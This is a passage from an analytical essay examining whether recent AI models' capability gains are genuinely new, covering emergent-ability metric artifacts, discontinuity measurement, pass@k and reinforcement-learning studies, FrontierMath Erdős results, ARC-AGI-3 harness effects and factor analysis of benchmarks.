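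The last column applies a point from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Once accuracy is high, the length of task a model can finish is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Real steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged for tokens. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, or make most of its mistakes on a few hard tasks. Either way, it will finish more tasks than the formula predicts.

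To test the argument, the researchers gave four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar sudden rise as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems, because 100 problems are too few to distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

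"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and finds that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. For LaMDA, the sudden gains disappeared when the second metric was replaced with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Finally, the paper describes producing sudden gains on purpose in small vision networks. In one type of network, the error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly as size increased, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.

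The arithmetic experiment is the strongest evidence, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps seen in language models. The 92% is harder to interpret, since tests may use those two metrics more often than others.

The argument is also weaker for multiple-choice tests, where there is no chain of tokens to get right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the general mechanism for such cases. If a model of size $s$ has an underlying score $Z_s$ and passes when that score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the test reports

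$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

This can change sharply while $Z_s$ changes smoothly. On a single question, a slight shift in probability from a wrong option to the right one can change the mark from 0 to 1. But a benchmark averages many questions. If they differ in difficulty, models will cross the threshold on some long before others, and the average will rise gradually. A sudden rise in the average requires many questions to change from wrong to right at about the same model size, which the threshold alone doesn't explain.

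Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier appeared to be mirages, but that language models might still have real ones.

The argument applies to recent releases too. If each search of a very long text took 20 independent steps, raising the accuracy per step from 95.1% to 98.5% would produce GPT-5.5's jump from 36.6% to 74.0%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the task breaks down this way, but the size of the gain is consistent with it.

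### A jump needs a stated scale

Changing the size axis of a graph, like changing the metric, can make a gain look more or less sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a well-known example in which a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. Accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling of size between the first two models and about 19 between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. But the gain per billion parameters falls from 1 point to less than half a point. Researchers usually plot size by doublings or tenfold steps, which makes the rise look sudden. The example also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show whether the ability arrived at once or gradually.

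Smoothly stretching an axis can't remove a true mathematical discontinuity. But companies release a finite number of models, so there is a gap between each model and the next, and whether that gap looks large depends on the scale. Anyone who calls progress discontinuous therefore has to say on what scale. The logistic curve in the ECI provides one possible scale.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, partly addresses this problem by measuring jumps in years. The group wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their trend. Its researchers estimate the earlier rate of progress, calculate how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate,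 the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Gains are easier to compare across technologies in years than in points or percentages, but the result still depends on the scale. Suppose a line of models, tested on 20-step tasks, goes from 80% to 90% accuracy per step in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next.

| Scale | First year | Second year | Second-year gain, in years at the first year's pace |
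|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | +10 points | +9 points | 0.9 |
| Full success, in points | +11 points | +70 points | 6.3 |
| Full success, as a multiple | ×10.5 | ×6.7 | 0.8 |

On the middle scale, the jump is 5.3 years after subtracting the year that passed. On the other two, progress was slightly slower in the second year than in the first. AI Impacts lets the researcher judge whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, which is the difference between the last two rows. It marks a jump as "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure surprising.

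The method has found real jumps. *I. The search for discontinuities*, an update on the project, reports that among 37 technological trends, ten events were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and five more were each worth between ten and a hundred years. The researchers looked for technologies likely to contain jumps, so these numbers don't show how common jumps are.

Claude Mythos Preview is about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires to call a jump substantial. That threshold is too demanding for a field this young, since OpenAI released GPT-1 only in 2018. A company could reasonably use a lower threshold, such as one year, if it chose the threshold and the scale before seeing the new model's score.

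### What stays abrupt

Some thresholds survive a change of metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by their loss on that text rather than by size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), models of every size performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

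The researchers rescored the two exam tests with continuous metrics and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones. A smooth Brier curve is therefore not always evidence that a skill is growing gradually, which may also weaken Schaeffer and colleagues' result for LaMDA.

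However, Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. They formalised this as a score that is zero above the threshold and rises steadily as loss falls below it. That is good evidence that one model can have an ability that another lacks, but not that the ability appears at full strength. The figure of 2.2 also can't be used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

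*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the scoring would not enable a network with too few layers to solve the task. The task is artificial, though, and it is unclear how many practical abilities have such a strict requirement.

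Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. At each model size, they repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had largely failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of loss.

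The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump because one run failed and the next succeeded. Models needed at least three layers to succeed, but many runs well above that minimum still failed. The size at which a single series of models suddenly improves can therefore be a poor guide to the minimum size required for the ability.

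Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in a small language model from the Qwen family. They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When exam material made up 10% of the mixture, some versions did at least as well as guessing, while others scored near zero because they couldn't produce a valid answer. So part of what looks like new knowledge on this exam may be learning the answer format. This probably doesn't explain all of the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

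*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden and random gains during the training of another family of small models, with ten seeds at each size. The gains happened as the models learned which parts of the text to attend to for a given task. If the same happens in much larger models, a new release could gain an ability partly by luck. Testing this by training many copies of a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

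### Can anyone see the gain coming?

An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable, so unpredictability, the second half of Wei and colleagues' definition, needs its own test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a smooth, predictable curve as the loss improved in 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed a late breakthrough. In others, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, were noisy, or had no trend.

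Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved smoothly while another group's scores rose and fell, although both groups had trained on some of the same text. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. A company that finds an unexpected gain should therefore first check that it tested the old and new models in the same way.

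*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting performance on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully chosen metrics. Later training makes prediction harder still for the models people use. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar amounts of training compute can differ greatly in reasoning and following instructions.

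Looking inside the model may work better. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with the same configuration and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction relies on a component that looks back at the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the training run.

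Howe then invented a language where the component was useful for another reason. As a warning sign, the component now gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the models couldn't learn induction, while a stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. The study is a single-author preprint on small models and a well-understood ability, and nobody has a comparable list of warning signs for skills such as proving theorems. Still, the study shows that an ability can appear abruptly in the scores and be predictable to someone who knows what to look for inside the model.

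### A new score or a new organisation

Krakauer and colleagues think the argument over sharp curves misses what makes emergence interesting. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system's parts organise themselves in a way that allows a simpler description. To predict how water flows through a pipe, an engineer needs to know the water's pressure and density but can ignore the individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. A sudden change also isn't proof of it, since a computer program may fail until someone adds its last line and then work perfectly.

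They list five conditions and ask for at least some of them:

- growth in the number of parts produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes through something like a phase transition, as water does when it freezes, and the new state has a new description;
- the system compresses information and uses the compressed form;
- it finds new basic elements with which to represent regularities;
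- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

A benchmark score can't establish most of these. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves and formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this uncertain, because another study described the representation as a collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

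They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which matters for OpenAI's slogan. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but nobody calls it intelligent. Intelligence, in their view, means solving many kinds of problem with a few ideas that are easy to adapt. They argued in 2025 that language models had at best shown emergent capability. The models of 2026 score much higher, but that alone doesn't refute the argument, which is about how models get their answers.

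This standard makes the claim of "a new class of intelligence" testable, although it is demanding, and "intelligence" in ordinary speech arguably doesn't require economy of effort. To meet the standard, OpenAI would have to show that GPT-5.5 represents or solves problems in a way that GPT-5.4 does not. Its launch results contain only scores, prices and testimonials, so they provide no evidence either way.

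### When a smooth gain changes what people do

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under an all-or-nothing score but gradually under a finer one. The finer score is usually the better guide for claims about how the model works, but the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for claims about what the model is good for. For example, an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct, even though a finer score such as token edit distance would give it most of the credit.

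Suppose a user can delegate a 20-step job to a model. Delegating saves an hour if every step is right and loses two hours to repairs if any step is wrong, so it saves time on average only if the model gets the whole job right more than two thirds of the time. At 90% accuracy per step, the user loses more than an hour and a half per job on average. At 99%, the user saves almost half an hour. Delegating switches from wasting time to saving it at around 98%, even if the model's accuracy has risen smoothly.

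Another user, who loses ten hours to each failure, would need the model to succeed 91% of the time, or about 99.5% accuracy per step. That user should keep doing the job by hand, even though the first user now relies on the same model. The first user can fairly say that the model is in a new class for this job. But that judgment depends on how much time a failure wastes, so the claim is about the model's use, not its workings.

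## Could an earlier model have done it with more attempts or better tools?

A claim that a model can do something new is true only if the model succeeds and earlier models fail. Developers can usually show that the new model succeeds, but they seldom test earlier models as carefully. An earlier model may have failed only because nobody gave it enough attempts, enough money or a suitable harness. With these, an earlier model might have produced GPT-5.5's Ramsey proof or found the software flaws that new models find.

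An ability is new, then, only if the predecessor lacks it under comparable elicitation, meaning the same tools, the same number of attempts and about the same spending. Testers also need to define "lacks" with a number, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even GPT-2 could in principle print a correct proof of a theorem that took mathematicians decades. A test can only establish that a model's chance of success is below some level, which depends on how many attempts the testers allow.

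### What repeated attempts reveal

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Someone who tried the model only once would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task.

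In practice nobody knows $p$. Testers run the model $n$ times on a problem, count the $c$ successes, and estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts from the $n$ that contain no success. The estimator comes from a 2021 paper on models that write code and is unbiased, meaning it gives the right value on average. The shortcut of replacing $p$ with $c/n$ in the first formula gives too low a value on average. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, the estimator gives 78% for pass@5 and the shortcut gives 67%.

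A benchmark score is an average over many problems, so the score with one attempt is a poor guide to the score with 100. Suppose a model scores 2% on a set of 100 problems with one attempt at each. If it has a 2% chance on every problem, its score with 100 attempts at each (pass@100) is 87%, but if it always solves the same two problems and never any others, its pass@100 is still 2%.

Real models fall somewhere between. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and eight in total, so each run missed two that the other solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* compares the 15 problems solved by a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, with the 13 that any model had previously solved in any run. Four of the 15 were not among those 13. These four are better evidence of a new ability than the rise in the record from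 19% to 31%, though an earlier model might have solved them with enough runs.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. If the task is a proof in Lean or a program that has to pass tests, a computer can check each attempt. An investor who gets two good forecasts out of 100 is no better off without a way to tell which two are good. Checking only the final answer can also mislead when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, blind guessing has a pass@10 of 94%.

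If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a user with a reliable automatic checker can already get a correct answer by running it many times, but a customer who takes the first answer will rarely get one. A developer who says that a successor introduced the ability to do the task should specify which of these users gained it.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them reliable?

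Researchers have used pass@k to study the training behind reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises scores a great deal. The model might have gained new abilities, or it might now solve every time the problems it used to solve once in a hundred attempts.

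Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, they tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems, using the same prompts for both versions. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva set, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and in problems with pictures.

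They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters themselves and followed its progress. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
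| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 training steps, the model solved more than four times as many practice problems as the base model on the first try, but fewer when both had 256 tries. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

The likely reason is that, in this kind of training, a model learns from its successful attempts. If it never solves a problem, it gets no reward and has no successful attempt to imitate. It also tries its rarer approaches less and less, including some that would have worked on other problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can take a model past this limit.

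The base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest ones. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They also tried distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can show when training has widened a model's range of abilities.

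The paper's summary overstates its results. After 150 training steps, models trained with six different algorithms all slightly beat the base model on a standard set of 500 problems when given 256 attempts per problem. They led by 0.2 to 1.2 points, or at most six problems. The range of problems the models could solve barely changed in short training runs and clearly shrank with longer training. The evidence that base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning is also thin, since part of it rests on responses to two problems.

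### The reply from ProRL

ProRL, a 2025 paper on much longer reinforcement learning, argues in response that the pattern holds mainly in fields such as mathematics, where base models have already had plenty of training. It argues that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do in other fields. Its method trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model and uses several techniques, including periodic resets, to keep the model from settling on a few approaches too early.

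Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models question by question, allowing from about a thousand to 16,384 attempts. For the second version, they sorted 3,404 questions by which model solved them at least once.

| Solved by | Mathematics | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Only the base model | 62 | 113 | 175 |
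| Neither | 127 | 666 | 793 |

ProRL's developers were right that gains are most likely outside mathematics, where 39 of the 48 newly solved questions lie. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. But losses outnumbered gains outside mathematics too. More often, the base model caught up when given more attempts. On a graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of the puzzles on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved them all with 2,048 attempts.

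Guessing is a serious problem when models get this many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly hit any given answer within 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models' final answers became less varied, which would give those models fewer correct guesses. The base model may therefore never have really solved some of the 175 "lost" questions. Guessing can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests.

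### Combining skills

A more recent paper, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), looks at tasks that a model has to solve in stages. It describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool. Reinforcement learning made no difference to what the model could solve by reasoning alone. On questions that needed two separate searches, reinforcement learning produced a net gain of 4, and training on expert examples produced a gain of 3. On questions where one search depended on the result of another, reinforcement learning again produced a gain of 4, while training on expert examples produced a loss of 4.

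According to the paper, reinforcement learning only shifts probability between strategies, but this can widen the range of solvable tasks if the base model already uses the right strategy occasionally. The experiment was small, with 200 training problems and a library of ten paragraphs to search. The kind of task also evidently matters a great deal, because the paper's result for expert examples conflicts with that of Wu and colleagues, who found that training on worked solutions kept or widened a model's range on all six of their mathematics tests.

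Suppose a task requires five skills, and a base model gets each of them right 10% of the time. It completes the full task about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each skill to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but any practical test would appear to show a new ability. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because one is describing the individual skills and the other is describing the full task.

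We don't yet know whether models combine skills this freely. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) studies this with algorithmic tasks, because researchers can specify each skill in them and graph which skills depend on which. In ordinary reasoning problems, it is hard to agree on what the separate skills are.

The experiments show that a large gain on the first attempt, which most launch tables report, is weak evidence of a new ability. They don't establish what happened inside GPT-5.5 or Astra. They used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial models without access to the base models.

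### Open problems at a fixed budget

Mathematics has many tasks that no earlier model or person is known to have completed, but announcements of solved problems rarely include the number of failures. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved ten open problems, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could go a lot further. Neither remark gives a success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success rate of 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the successes clustered around easier problems.

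Epoch AI published a more controlled test in September. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and interest, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so nobody has to judge whether a long argument is convincing. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time, without human help or internet access.

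A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Even a fixed budget turned out to be hard to enforce. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged the model at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. When Epoch later recalculated the costs, Astra's failed attempts came to between $545 and $572. Epoch also stopped counting a third success, which had gone over budget at $405. The correction is fair to the other models, though Astra might have approached the work differently if it had been told its true budget.

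Epoch made further attempts with Astra alone, often with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and the model resolved five conjectures across them.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | How many colours a network needs if every small part is nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
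| 1 | How tightly one can pack numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Whether a network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the links in a network can grow if it must avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. Astra's 3% is therefore much closer to always solving the same few problems than to having a small chance on every one. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, but that assumes working through a fresh list of problems, and spending the same amount on one chosen problem may well produce nothing.

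The set is weaker as a test of whether the ability was new, because the earlier models had only one attempt at each problem. The four models failed all eight of their attempts at problems 74 and 126. If they all had the same chance of success, eight failures are good evidence that the chance was below about 31%, but not that it was below 5%. Astra succeeded in all eight of its further attempts at these problems, which is equally good evidence that its chance is above about 69%. Astra is therefore more reliable on these two problems, but Sol may still be able to solve them occasionally. Epoch could test this by giving Sol 20 more attempts at each for at most $12,000, about a twentieth of what the Astra attempts cost.

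A model could also find a correct argument and still fail because it reached its spending limit while writing the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof about distances between points. It took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The problems were therefore closer to being solved than the September scores suggested, but only attempts under Epoch's rules can show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from larger budgets.

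### ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If one player reaches a given standard at chess after 50 games and another needs 50 million, they have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do.

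ARC-AGI-3 puts this into practice with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, which is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, although humans can solve all of them.

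Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

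| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward the notes a model writes down but not its private reasoning. The provider adapter keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. The choice of harness has a larger effect than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points.

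OpenAI had made the case for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every action because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

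This is the clearest case of an earlier model using better tools to do what it had seemed unable to do. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, is misleading because the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage made the same mistake. A fairer comparison includes each model's scores in both conditions. The figures for the GPT-6.2 models are from ARC Prize, as quoted by thezvi.

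| Model | Tested by | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, on public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | ARC Prize | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra scores far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in both columns, even though Sol's figures come from public games, on which it scored higher than its official 7.8%. The better harness explains much of Astra's 99.9%, but not its lead over Sol. Earlier models could already play these games, but as far as anyone has shown, Astra is the first to complete nearly every level efficiently.

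### Whether the harness counts

The case for judging the model together with its adapter is that nobody uses a model without a harness. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A test that erases a model's reasoning after each move measures its performance under a handicap that users will never impose. The two settings also contain no information about the games. The complaint about optimised prompts that Live Science reported is weaker here, because the important change was to the model's memory.

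ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the standard harness. It gives every company's models the same conditions, and outsiders can read the notes a model carries forward, while the adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Deciding what to write down is also arguably part of learning a game. The standard harness now distinguishes between models better, too. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are 15.4 points apart in the standard harness but 1.8 points apart in the adapter, where the test is saturated.

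Both arguments can be right because they are about different questions. A test of what a product can do should include its harness, provided that customers get the same harness and it has no knowledge of the test built into it. A test of whether the model improved should give the model and its predecessor the same harness. Some harnesses provide more than memory. In an experimental harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other small programs for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is sensible because the human testers had no such tools.

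### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Its best evidence is that in the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games, but says it was wrong. It also noticed that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they grasp it, to play about as efficiently as people. This may make total scores rise steeply, because a small improvement in working out the rules can turn a failed level into a nearly perfect one.

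Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs inside the game, but Chollet's standard of efficiency also includes how much training the player had beforehand. The games require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, which limits the advantage of a model that has read most of the internet. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and you couldn't tell from a high score alone.

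In a testimonial on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. The foundation's report says that Astra cleared the bar set by the test, but does not claim that the model is AGI. The foundation said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where GPT-6.2 Astra still falls about 30 points short. On that view, the score in the standard harness counts against calling either Astra model AGI, and a perfect score would remove that objection without proving the claim.

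## Does the model have a different mix of abilities?

Two models can have the same overall score and be good at different things. One may write excellent code but misread diagrams, while the other does the reverse. A developer could fairly call a model different in kind because of its ability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses, even if its overall score were exactly on trend. Every model is better at some things than at others, so the profile has to differ from those of other models at about the same level. To judge that, we need to know which abilities usually go together.

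### How factor analysis works

Psychologists study this question in people with factor analysis, and researchers now apply the method to models. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst puts all the columns on the same scale and calculates how strongly each pair correlates. If the models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, the two share variation, and a factor is an unobserved ability that would explain it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic model as

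$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's benchmark scores, $f$ is the model's level on each factor, and $e$ is what the factors don't explain, such as luck or the quirks of one benchmark. Each number in $L$ is a loading, the amount one benchmark's score rises when one factor rises by one unit.

Suppose a single factor underlies scores on tests of coding, mathematics and history, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings: 0.72 for coding and mathematics, 0.45 for coding and history, and 0.40 for mathematics and history. The analyst sees only the correlations and estimates the loadings from them. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, so this factor explains 81% of the variation in coding but only 25% in history. A geography test that also had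 a loading of 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.25 with history. If the correlation is 0.7 instead, history and geography share something that the single factor misses, and the analysis needs a second factor.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to check construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also correlate more with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, which is called discriminant validity. Kearns points out that without discriminant validity, "mathematical ability" may only be another name for doing well on benchmarks.

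AI benchmarks easily meet the first condition but barely meet the second. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

### A general component and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham looked for variation in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. He used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but doesn't separate shared variation from noise. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

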